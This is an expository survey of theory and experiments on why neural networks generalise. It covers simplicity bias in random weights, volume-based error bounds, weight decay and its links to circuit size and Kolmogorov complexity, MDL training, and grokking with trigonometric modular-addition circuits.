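A correlation between simplicity and volume does not show that the bias causes good generalisation, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the causal claim by changing the strength of the bias. The size of the starting weights hardly affects the bias in ReLU networks, so they used tanh, an S-shaped function, instead. A deep tanh network becomes chaotic when its starting weights are large, and its simplicity bias weakens.

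Their networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. They measured the prior from 100 million random samples, with the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, ranging from 1 to 8. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until no errors remained and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly does no better than chance on the test inputs.

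On simple targets, the networks with large starting weights (σ_w = 8) made significantly more errors than those with small ones (σ_w = 1). Both did poorly on very complex targets. The networks with small starting weights typically settled on functions simpler than the target, while those with large starting weights settled on more complex ones.

Even at σ_w = 8 the simplicity bias was enormous by ordinary standards: the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. It still failed to produce good generalisation, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of complexity K is

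P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α = 1, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. When α = 0.9, functions that are 100 bits more complex are, taken together, 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. The measured P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and was heavily skewed towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training from the prior. For a training set S with m examples, the prediction was

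P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where ε(K) is the error rate of the functions of complexity K that come closest to the target. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits all m examples. To calculate the prediction they needed only random networks and the target function. It captured the main trends in the complexity of 1,000 trained networks, for three targets and several sizes of training set. Averaging over the five closest functions, the single closest or the closest 50 gave much the same result.

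They also trained wider tanh networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Error again increased with σ_w, and random networks with larger weights produced more complex functions. These networks were too large for the full prediction, so the evidence that the same mechanism operates in them is that they show similar patterns.

In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, one referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and wanted a title that mentioned only ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. The team compared their small network to the Ising model, a grid of interacting arrows that physicists use to study magnetism. They added that the infinitely wide version gives very similar results, and that their network can compute all 2^128 functions and so could easily overfit. These points answer the complaint about the size of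 the network well, but they are less convincing about the size of the task, since a truth table of 128 bits has little room for the long procedures that make program length and circuit size diverge.

### Why simple functions have more copies

In a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, traces the bias to the fact that simple things can be written in more ways. The argument is easiest to follow for programs. Suppose every program is a string of exactly L bits, and all 2^L strings are equally likely. If a computation needs only l bits, and the machine ignores whatever comes after them, the remaining L − l bits can take any values. The computation then has 2^(L−l) copies, and its share of all strings is

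2^(L−l) / 2^L = 2^(−l)

Nobody has to build in a preference for short programs, because a uniform choice among long strings already contains one.

The leap-year program that defines `leap` once and calls it three times is 872 bits long, while the one that spells out the test for each year is 1,464 bits long. Both print the same answers, but the shorter program has 2^592 times as many padded copies. A random draw from the copies of both programs would therefore almost always return one that calls a stored function.

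Unused weights in a network act like the padding. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights stored at 8 bits each, with all settings equally likely. If setting 10 of the weights to exact values is enough to compute a function, whatever the others are, the function's volume is at least 2^(−80). A way of computing it that needs exact values for 20 weights contributes only 2^(−160). A weight that only has to fall within a particular sixteenth of its range uses up 4 bits instead of 8.

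To apply one operation at 16 successive stages, a feedforward network needs 16 copies of it, each in its own set of layers, and the weights in every copy must take suitable values. Repeating an operation in depth therefore reduces the volume of weight space that implements the function, much as it increases circuit size, unless the network can get the same result by constraining fewer weights. Repeating an operation across a text doesn't require extra copies, because each transformer layer applies the same MLP weights at every token position.

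### An error bound for networks

Bushnaq turns the argument about volume into a guarantee for an idealised learner. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a finite region of weight space and updates it by Bayes' rule as labelled examples arrive. It predicts each label by averaging over all weight settings rather than using just one.

Choose any function f* that the network can compute, and any tolerance ε. Consider all the weight settings whose log-probabilities match those of f* to within ε bits on every possible input. Let C be the cost of hitting that region:

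C = log2(volume of all weight space / volume of the matching region)

The matching settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives n labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that f* gives them. The average over all settings therefore satisfies

P(labels) ≥ 2^(−C) × 2^(−nε) × P*(labels)

Taking logarithms, and measuring loss in bits as before, gives the bound:

loss of the learner ≤ loss of f* + C + nε

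If C is 10,000 bits, ε is 0.001 and there are a million labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that of f* by at most 11,000 bits, or 0.011 bits per label. A smaller ε reduces the last term but shrinks the matching region, which raises C. The best ε gets smaller as the number of labels grows.

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that changes partway through, such as outdoor photographs followed by indoor ones. However, it applies only to the total, so the learner could make up to 10,000 bits' worth of extra mistakes right after the change. The bound is also useful only if some function with a reasonable volume predicts well on both kinds of photograph.

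Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a closely related volume. It considers the weight settings whose average error on the training distribution is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w whose excess error is w², an error below 0.0001 requires w to lie within 0.01 of zero. The width of the region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess error is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, ten times as much room, and λ = 1/4. A weight that makes no difference at all adds nothing to λ. A low learning coefficient therefore means that a solution tolerates many changes to the weights, and with ε = 1/n the cost of finding it is about λ log2 n bits.

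Members of Bushnaq's region must agree with f* on every input, whereas members of Watanabe's need only be accurate on average over the training distribution, so a version of λ for Bushnaq's region would presumably be larger. Bushnaq leaves open how much larger, and whether the sampling methods researchers use to estimate λ in real networks would work for this version.

Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that even the standard theory fits real networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* grants that its formula is exact for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity, but argues that networks with many weights may need exponentially more data than anyone has. In networks that learn modular addition, the volume depends mainly on how each neuron's weights are distributed, and the geometry around a single best solution does not determine it. The theory also needs a clear gap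 between directions in weight space that matter and directions that do not, but measurements of real weight matrices show a gradual decline. Vaintrob's objection concerns the exponent and does not affect Bushnaq's inequality, because the inequality holds for any amount of data. However, turning the inequality into a number for a large network requires an estimate of C, which runs into the same difficulty.

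### Spare weights are not fully free

The error bound would connect networks to short programs if C were close to program length. Bushnaq breaks this into two conjectures about two idealised Bayesian learners. One learner averages over programs with limited time and memory, and the other averages over weight settings.

Conjecture 1 is that the program learner does nearly as well as the network learner, with an extra loss of at most the number of bits needed to describe the architecture as a program. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any required precision.

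Conjecture 2 is the reverse, that the network learner does nearly as well as the program learner, plus an extra loss for setting up a simulated computer in the weights. If both were true, switching from programs to networks would be almost like switching from one programming language to another. Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is probably false for networks in general. The proof defines a network so broadly that the definition includes a family of polynomials, and a random polynomial is unlikely to behave like a random program.

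The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it for such transformers. In one attempt, each bit of a program's code had its own ReLU neuron. A short program then leaves many neurons unused, and these must not fire. A very negative bias (a constant added to the neuron's weighted sum) keeps a neuron from firing and lets its other weights vary widely, but not without limit, because large enough incoming weights would overcome the bias and make the neuron fire.

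Padding does not reduce a program's share of random strings, but each spare neuron here uses up part of the available volume. If a spare neuron were inactive only when its bias fell in the lowest quarter of its range, each one would reduce the volume by a factor of 4, or 2 bits, and a million of them would reduce it by 2 million bits. Bushnaq's attempts at a proof ended with the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 would lower the guaranteed share of a 10,000-bit program from 2^(−10,000) to 2^(−20,000). The conjecture could still be true, since a better way of storing programs in weights might leave the spare weights unconstrained. Until someone finds one, the padding argument is a proof only for programs and applies to networks by analogy.

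### Short programs with little volume

The simplicity-bias bound implies that a function with a large volume must have a short description, but a function with a short description may still have a tiny volume or none. Solomonoff induction also guarantees that any function with a short description gets a substantial prior probability, which lets it learn any computable pattern. The bound would hold even for a network that could compute only constant functions, so alone it explains very little about what networks can learn.

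Copying is a simple counterexample. A program that copies a string of bits needs one short loop, whatever the length of the string. A fully connected feedforward network (one in which every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer) needs separate weights to link each input bit to its output bit. Suppose the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, so the last bit is always 1. The copying program also handles even numbers correctly. In the network, nothing favours copying the last bit over always outputting 1, and the weights that copy the other bits don't help.

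A test for palindromes has the same structure. A program compares the first bit with the last, moves inwards and repeats, while the network needs a separate comparison for each pair. The gap between program length and network size is even larger for a procedure that runs many times in sequence. The earlier subroutine, applied a million times, still has a short program but needs 10 billion gates. The function has a volume of exactly zero in any network too small to hold the equivalent of those gates.

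Valle Pérez and colleagues have a partial reply. Statistical lower bounds show that a function produced by random weights typically has a probability close to the ceiling, at least on a logarithmic scale. Simple functions far below the ceiling should therefore rarely turn up. This is true, but random weights rarely produce any function with a tiny volume, whatever the reason for it. The lower bounds describe the functions that networks usually compute, and don't guarantee a probability near the ceiling for copying, palindromes or any other particular short program.

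The experiments do not identify Kolmogorov complexity as the relevant measure either. Besides missing hidden regularities, Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues answer that Lempel-Ziv is not special, because other measures give similar correlations. This agreement makes the general finding more robust, but it also means the data cannot distinguish between the explanations. The results fit a bias towards short formulas or low sensitivity about as well as a bias towards short programs. Only a bias towards short programs would favour a stored function that the network calls at several successive stages.

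For images and other real inputs, a string of output labels also discards information about how similar the inputs are. Networks may favour functions that change little between similar inputs, which would explain good interpolation without any tendency towards short programs. The discrete measures are practical because estimating P(f) requires functions that one can count, but they were not designed to detect this smoothness.

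### Does training sample by volume?

Everything so far concerns random weights or ideal Bayesian learners, while real networks learn by gradient descent. For a seven-input target, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how often training found each function that fits the examples and compared this with the probability from the Gaussian process. The two agreed closely, with some scatter.

The agreement was much weaker when the researchers calculated the prior with a smaller spread of weights. They also used two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, because ordinary SGD did not reach zero error on this task. In separate networks trained on images, the weights after training varied far less than under the prior, and the researchers suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than would be expected from volume alone.

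Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, extended the comparison to a range of architectures and datasets. SGD found each function about as often as random sampling of the weights would. Some agreement is unsurprising, because functions that occupy a larger volume of weight space are easier for gradient descent to find.

However, a function's volume in weight space doesn't help if gradient descent has no path to it. Suppose the right answer is the parity of ten particular bits out of 50. A short program or a modest set of weights can compute it. But a network that misses even one of the ten bits does no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which bits to use until the network has found all ten.

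Vaintrob raises this case in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni. Vaintrob thinks training favours solutions that are efficient changes to what the network already does, and that each one needs a "learning story" connecting it to a generic starting point. Vaintrob says the solution with the largest volume is "not in fact learnable in any interesting real-world context", and expects the solutions that training does find to be more modular than the optimal ones. Bushnaq agrees that what gradient descent can find strongly affects what networks learn, and describes the volume account as a simplified first story.

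The two positions are compatible on small tasks, where training can reach most of the functions that fit and volume determines which one it finds. They diverge on tasks where several parts must work together before any of them reduces the error. For example, a stored function with callers is useless until other parts of the network supply its input and use its output. Training could build it gradually if each part were useful on its own at first, but the volume of the complete solution does not guarantee that.

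Mingard, Rees and colleagues also limit their claim. They aim to explain why networks with more weights than data generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method introduces. They also expect SGD to matter for feature learning, in which a network forms internal detectors suited to its data. An internal function would be a learned feature in this sense, so its frequency in random networks is weak evidence about whether training produces it.

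## What small weights imply about circuit size and program length

Random weights already favour some functions over others. Engineers add a further preference during training, most commonly through weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Two theorems link small weights to simple functions, where "simple" means having a small circuit in networks without loops and a short program in networks that can loop.

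### How weight decay works

In its original form, weight decay adds a penalty to the error, so that training minimises

error + (λ/2) × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_m²)

where θ₁ to θ_m are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a step size of η, gradient descent then updates each weight by the rule

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × slope of the error

If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight with no effect on the error shrinks to about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.005% after 100,000. Other weights settle where the error gradient from the training examples balances the decay.

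*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) credits Anders Krogh and John Hertz with formalising weight decay in 1991. The penalty acts like a Gaussian prior on the weights, but most modern training shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the correspondence is no longer exact. Weights can also be small for other reasons, such as random noise in training and early stopping, so results about small weights can matter even without weight decay.

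The sum of squares is one example of a weight norm. The general form is

‖θ‖_p^p = |θ₁|^p + |θ₂|^p + … + |θ_m|^p

where p = 2 gives the sum of squares and p = 1 gives the sum of absolute sizes.

A network with a small sum of squared weights can still have many working parts. Suppose a neuron can read 100 identical copies of a signal. A weight of 0.01 on each copy has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a single copy, but the squares add up to 0.01 instead of 1. A theorem that connects norms with complexity has to account for this spreading. Jacot uses a different norm, and Musat allows only weights on a fixed grid of values.

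### Pruning a network into a circuit

Jacot studies residual networks, or ResNets. These are feedforward networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer's residual stream. The norm takes into account how much each weight matters to the output. In its simplest form it is

R = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m

where aᵢ is the absolute size of weight i multiplied by the typical change in the output per unit change in that weight. Spreading a weight over 100 copies of a signal leaves R the same.

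A network with a small R can lose most of its connections without much harm. The pruning is random, and the surviving weights grow to compensate. For example, a weight of 0.01 might survive one time in 100 and take the value 1 when it does. If weight i survives with probability qᵢ, about Σqᵢ connections remain, and the expected squared error in the output is roughly Σaᵢ²/qᵢ. The best tradeoff makes qᵢ proportional to aᵢ. To keep the error below ε, the network then needs at most about

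R² / ε²

connections. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million or a trillion. Each remaining multiplication and addition needs only enough bits for the required accuracy, so the pruned network becomes a Boolean circuit of about the same size, up to a logarithmic factor.

This version of the argument is a heuristic because it ignores interactions among many changes. The proof uses a stricter form of R that also accounts for how much an error in one layer can grow before it reaches the output. Both forms are weighted sums of absolute values, but ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squares, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

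### Building a network from a circuit

In the other direction, Jacot turns circuits into ResNets. With −1 for false and 1 for true, AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR becomes the maximum, and NOT becomes a change of sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these. The maximum, for instance, is

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

Minimum and maximum operations pass one of their inputs through unchanged, so they never magnify a small error. This keeps R roughly proportional to the number of gates, apart from a factor that grows with depth. A circuit with L equal layers counts as √L times its actual size, so 10,000 gates count as 10,000 in one layer and as 100,000 in 100 layers. This factor would increase R for functions that the network applies in sequence, but Jacot suspects it comes from the method of proof.

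Real-valued inputs need an extra step, because the binary digits of a number change abruptly as it crosses from one grid point to the next. For an input with d coordinates, the network finds d + 1 surrounding grid points, evaluates the circuit at each, and averages the results, weighted by how close each point is to the input. A feedforward network needs d + 1 copies of the circuit side by side to do this.

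The two constructions do not match exactly. To approximate a function to within ε, the network adds up a series of circuits, each of which corrects the total by a smaller amount than the last. The largest circuit, with G gates, makes corrections of about size ε, so it adds about εG to R. Pruning the network back into a circuit then gives up to

R² / ε² = (εG)² / ε² = G²

gates. If the best circuit has 10,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of about 100 million, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. That leaves room for a great deal of duplication. A network could hold thousands of unnecessary copies of the same machinery and still satisfy the guarantee.

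Jacot thinks the worst case may arise only when a circuit's intermediate results are highly irregular. The guarantee is much better for functions built from smooth stages. Suppose each stage has ten inputs and can be differentiated twice. The best possible circuit size then grows as ε^(−5), and the guaranteed size grows as ε^(−6.5). Squaring the best possible size would give ε^(−10). At ε = 0.1, these three sizes are 100,000, about 3 million and 10 billion gates, again ignoring constants.

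A small R also requires some smoothness. A network needs a very steep slope to imitate the jump in a step function, which makes R large even though the circuit is tiny. The ResNet norm therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness, and storing a function once instead of copying it for each use improves neither.

### When the search becomes convex

Finding the smallest circuit for a function is normally a brute-force search through separate designs, with no gradual path between them. Jacot shows, surprisingly, that part of this problem is convex. A set of functions is convex if every average of its members is also in the set. In a convex problem, descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum.

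Suppose the number of gates needed to approximate a function to within ε grows as

gates ≈ ε^(−γ)

With γ = 3, for example, halving the error takes eight times as many gates. Jacot proves that for any γ greater than 2, the functions with that γ form a convex set, up to a constant factor.

Averaging about 1/ε² randomly chosen functions from a set estimates the average of the whole set to within ε, however large the set is. Most of the chosen functions can use rough circuits with few gates, and only a few need accurate ones. When γ is above 2, these few accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the average takes only a constant factor more gates than a single function. Jacot calls this the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the standard name for random sampling methods. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on published measurements of how they improve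 with more data. At that value, halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many gates.

The convexity applies to functions, but gradient descent changes weights, and R is generally not convex in the weights. Jacot reports early signs that training adds roughly one new sub-circuit each time it leaves a plateau in the error. If this holds in general, a network could learn a sum of simple circuits one at a time, which would be much easier than finding the whole sum at once. No one has yet proved that gradient descent learns this way.

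### Listing the weights of a looped network

Musat considers a transformer that applies a single layer repeatedly until one of its neurons signals it to stop. After each round, the network gains another token position to use as memory, so it has no fixed limit on time or space. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For any function f that a program can compute on every input, the theorem is

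smallest ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Every nonzero weight on this grid has size at least δ, so a weight can't be split into ever smaller weights over many copies of a signal. The left-hand side is at least the number of nonzero weights, and equals it when they all have size δ. The result therefore holds for every p ≥ 1, including p = 2, the sum of squares that weight decay reduces.

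The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has N nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, and deleting them leaves about N neurons at most. The program lists the remaining connections. Recording how many go into each neuron takes a few bits per weight, and so does recording their values. The main expense is the address of the neuron that each connection comes from, which takes log2 N bits. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network from the list, so

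K(f) ≤ N log2 N + constant × N

The list includes the layer's weights once, no matter how many times the network applies them. A ResNet that performed the same computation without loops would need a separate entry for each layer.

### Storing a program in the zeros

The second half of the proof turns a program into a network. Each weight can take only a few values, so the values alone store very little information, and the proof uses the positions of the nonzero weights to store more. A 4 × 4 grid of weights with exactly three nonzero entries has 560 possible arrangements, enough to store 9 bits even if all three entries have the same value. In a larger grid, each nonzero weight has more possible positions, so its position carries more information.

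Musat's network reads this grid one cell per round. Two sets of neurons point to the current row and column, and the network copies the program from the grid into its token positions. It then runs the program by simulating a universal Turing machine, with the token positions as the tape and one neuron marking the current place on it. Attention looks up the neighbouring positions, and the MLP applies the machine's rules.

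The machine needs the same number of weights for every program. The number of weights needed to read the grid grows with the program, but more slowly than the number of nonzero weights in the grid. So for long enough programs, nearly all of the norm comes from the stored program. Since that program can define a subroutine once and call it in a loop, repeating a computation 16 times adds almost nothing to the smallest possible norm.

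### A program of one million bits

For a program of one million bits, log2 K is about 19.9, so the theorem's rate gives about 50,200 nonzero weights of the smallest size. Each weight stores roughly 20 bits through its position.

At this program length, the network in the proof needs eight times as many nonzero weights as the theorem's rate, before counting the simulated machine. Its grid has about 2,500 rows and columns and 375,000 nonzero weights, and the reading apparatus adds about 28,000. The grid's weight count comes within 10% of the rate only for programs of about 10^113 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

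The size of the step matters too. Most of the weights in the reading apparatus have size 1, however small δ is. With δ = 1/16, the squares of these weights alone add up to about 22,700, while the theorem's rate corresponds to a total of only 196. A better construction might approach the limit much sooner, but for programs of realistic length the theorem gives only a trend and doesn't estimate how many weights to expect.

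Reading the grid would also take more than six million rounds before the program could start. The theorem does not account for this time, because Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time.

### From the smallest norm to a trained network

Jacot and Musat both describe the best possible weights, which training may not find. The program in Musat's network is useless until the grid, the reading apparatus and the simulated machine are all in place, and changing a few bits of a working program usually breaks it. It is hard to see how gradient descent could build such a network step by step, although other networks with a similarly small norm might be easier to reach.

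Weight decay must also have the right strength. Musat proves that the best solution to the ordinary training problem, error plus penalty, compresses the data almost as well as the best program, for tasks of growing complexity. The result requires the penalty for each weight of the smallest size to be about log2 of the total code length. If the shortest combined description of rule and data takes a million bits, that is about 20 bits per weight. An engineer would therefore need a rough idea of the answer's complexity to choose the strength of the weight decay.

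The result also does not carry over from the smallest norm to random weights. Earlier experiments found that random feedforward networks strongly favour simple functions. Musat looked for a similar link between random looped networks and short programs, drawing every weight independently from the same distribution as network size grew without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, almost no networks have a small norm. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything, because output requires at least two nonzero weights to connect to the same neuron, and a few weights scattered across an enormous network almost never do.

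A prior cannot fall by only a constant factor for each extra unit of norm. The number of different functions grows faster than such a prior falls, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether distributions with ever more nonzero weights could favour short programs in some other way.

Even a network that reached the minimum might not look modular. In Musat's construction, a function that the stored program calls a thousand times has no neurons of its own. Its code is part of a grid that looks almost random, and the neurons that run it also run the rest of the program. Someone who searched the weights for a learned circuit would find a simulated computer and have to decode the grid to find the function.

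Clustered wiring can even be a disadvantage. If all of a network's connections stay within small groups of neurons, the address of the neuron each weight connects to takes fewer bits, so each weight stores less information. With N neurons in groups of √N, an address takes half as many bits, so the network needs about twice as many weights to store the same program.

### Training for a short description

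Training could also minimise description length directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply two-part MDL, with the network's weights as the hypothesis. Describing the weights takes log2(1/P) bits, where P is their prior probability, so choosing a prior raises the same problem as choosing a language. They prove that some priors for transformers are asymptotically as good as any other. With these priors, as the limits on the network's time and memory increase, the shortest combined description of weights and labels approaches the length the best program could achieve, up to a constant that does not depend on the data.

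The proof puts the program in a series of extra tokens at the start of the input. One weight in each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) stores one bit, and the other weights of the network act as an interpreter. The first version of the prior gives probability only to networks built this way, so it is of little practical use. The second version is a mixture of bell curves that training can adjust, so weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few common values. The code also spends bits only on the precision that each weight needs, and weights beyond the end of the program need none. Unused weights, which were the obstacle in Bushnaq's attempted proof about random networks, therefore add nothing to the description length, but only if the prior is fitted to the construction.

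Shaw and colleagues tested the second version on parity. After training, they measured accuracy on longer strings, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
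| Set by hand | Shortest description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective measures simplicity better and strongly favours the right solution, but at least on this task, it did not make that solution much easier to find. Training from random weights found a solution whose description is more than 3,000 times as long. The researchers found a likely cause in a smaller network trained to copy its input, where the adjustable prior had collapsed into a single broad hump, while the hand-set solution relied on several narrow peaks. They suggest training methods that prevent this collapse, or different objectives altogether.

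Their analysis also shows that sharing weights between layers affects the guaranteed description length. When all layers use the same weights, standard compression methods can bring the description to within a logarithmic term of the program's length. When every layer has its own weights and the encoding doesn't use repetition, the guaranteed length also grows with the program's running time, because each extra step needs another layer.

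### Repetition without loops

A suitable description language can describe repeated blocks briefly, even in a feedforward network. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) translates programs in a small language into feedforward ReLU networks. Most statements become one or two layers. A `for` loop becomes a long series of identical blocks, one for each possible pass. The network contains every copy, but the language that describes its weights has a symbol for "repeat this k times". The description therefore includes the block only once, plus about log2 k for the number of repetitions.

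The main example is a program that tests whether a number n is prime. It multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 to n and checks whether any product equals n. Multiplication is a loop of additions, so the program has three nested loops. For inputs up to N, the construction repeats the contents of each loop N² + 1 times. With N = 1,000, the innermost layers appear about 10^18 times, which makes the network too large to build even though its description is short.

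The discount applies only to consecutive copies. The programming language allows one function to call another, but Chatterjee and Sudijono write out every call in full before translating the program. A function used inside a loop therefore counts once, while a function called from two places counts twice.

They then imagine a learner that picks the network with the shortest description among all those that fit n random examples. For numbers up to N, its expected error rate in testing for primes is at most

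C × L³V² × 2 ln N / n

where L is the number of statements in the program, V is the number of variables, and C is an unspecified constant. The proof counts short descriptions, much like the argument of Pinon and colleagues for programs and circuits. Nothing tells the learner to look for primes.

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so a useful learner must beat always answering "not prime". Up to one billion, that answer is wrong only about 5% of the time. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, so L³V² is 107,811. Even if C were 1, the learner would need about 90 million examples before the formula guaranteed an error below 5%. The result is still an achievement because the number of examples needed to beat the trivial answer grows only as (ln N)².

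Chatterjee and Sudijono's only method for finding the shortest network is brute force, and their theorem does not cover gradient descent. The theorem also guarantees only correct outputs, so the shortest network might compute them differently from the program that generated the data. For example, if every number in the training set were composite, the shortest network would output "not prime" for every input.

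## Whether trained networks learn short algorithms or many special cases

Theorems about the smallest possible weights describe an ideal network that gradient descent may never reach. Researchers analyse the internal computations of trained networks to find out what training produces. The best-understood example is a small transformer that first memorises sums modulo 113 and later computes them with trigonometry.

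### Addition on a circle

The method is easier to follow on a clock face, which adds modulo 12. Each number becomes an angle, at 30° per hour, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add 8 and 7, it starts from these values:

8 → A = 240°, cosine −0.5, sine −0.866

7 → B = 210°, cosine −0.866, sine −0.5

Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

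cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. The network picks its answer without ever reading off this angle. It scores each candidate by the cosine of the gap between the candidate's angle and the angle of the sum, then chooses the highest score. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

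With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the numbers next to it. Trained networks widen this gap by using several circles at once. A circle of frequency k multiplies every angle by k, so on the clock face with frequency 5, each hour is a step of 150° instead of 30°. When the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 5, the right answer scores 2 and the next-highest answers score 1, so the gap is 1, compared with 0.13 for frequency 1 alone.

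A lookup table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. The circle method with five frequencies needs 1,130 cosines and sines for the inputs and another 1,130 for the candidate answers. At 8 bits each, these take about 18,000 bits, plus the weights that combine them. The table and the list of cosines and sines are both far longer than the Python expression `(a+b)%113`, which takes 72 bits. If the modulus were ten times as large, the table would be about 150 times as long, while the list would be less than 20 times as long.

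### The delayed switch

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that small networks can begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, a phenomenon known as grokking. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a version in which the network trains on about 30% of the sums. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumps to nearly 100%. The circles appear in the weights only at about the time of the jump.

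The training error was already close to zero, so a better fit to the training data can't explain why the network switched from memorised answers to the trigonometric method. The essay attributes the switch to weight decay, which favours the solution with smaller weights. Accuracy on unseen examples jumps slightly after the trigonometric method forms, when the network loses its memorised answers.

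Description length would predict a similar switch. Memorising 30% of the table takes about 26,000 bits, more than the 18,000 needed for the cosines and sines. As with the two leap-year rules, the general method is shorter only with enough data, in this case about 2,650 training sums. This count is rough because it assumes 8 bits per value and ignores the weights that combine the values.

### Later corrections

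In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric method in networks that used between three and eight frequencies. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, which they called the "pizza", as opposed to the original "clock". The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint between 240° and 210° lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, which is 90° again. Opposite points, such as 8 and 2, average to the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so other frequencies have to cover those cases. Some networks contain both methods.

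*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its own circle, and the right answer is the one the groups share. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and in plain feedforward networks with one to four layers.

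They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm, with probability at least p, whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For a modulus of n = 113, with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough to guarantee a lead of 0.6. With a modulus a thousand times as large, 11 are enough.

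These results complicate the claim that training found the shortest method. A single frequency would give the right answer to every sum and need far fewer stored values, but networks rarely learn it, because the correct answer would score only slightly above the others. One-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn all 56 possible frequencies, which gives the correct answer its largest lead. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies. Training on this task therefore favours a sizeable lead as well as a compact method, and the architecture affects the balance between them.

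### The program-synthesis hypothesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman hypothesizes that training searches for simple programs, where a program is anything composed of small pieces that each take only a few inputs. The direct evidence includes modular addition and, in the image classifier InceptionV1, a dog-head detector that draws on earlier detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

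Furman also offers indirect evidence. An arbitrary smooth function of a million pixels would require an impossible number of weights, so the functions that networks learn must have special structure. Small networks can compute functions that have small Boolean circuits. A network that generalises well from real labels can also memorise random ones, and Furman's explanation is that a short program can produce the real labels but not the random ones. Networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, perhaps because few good programs exist for each task.

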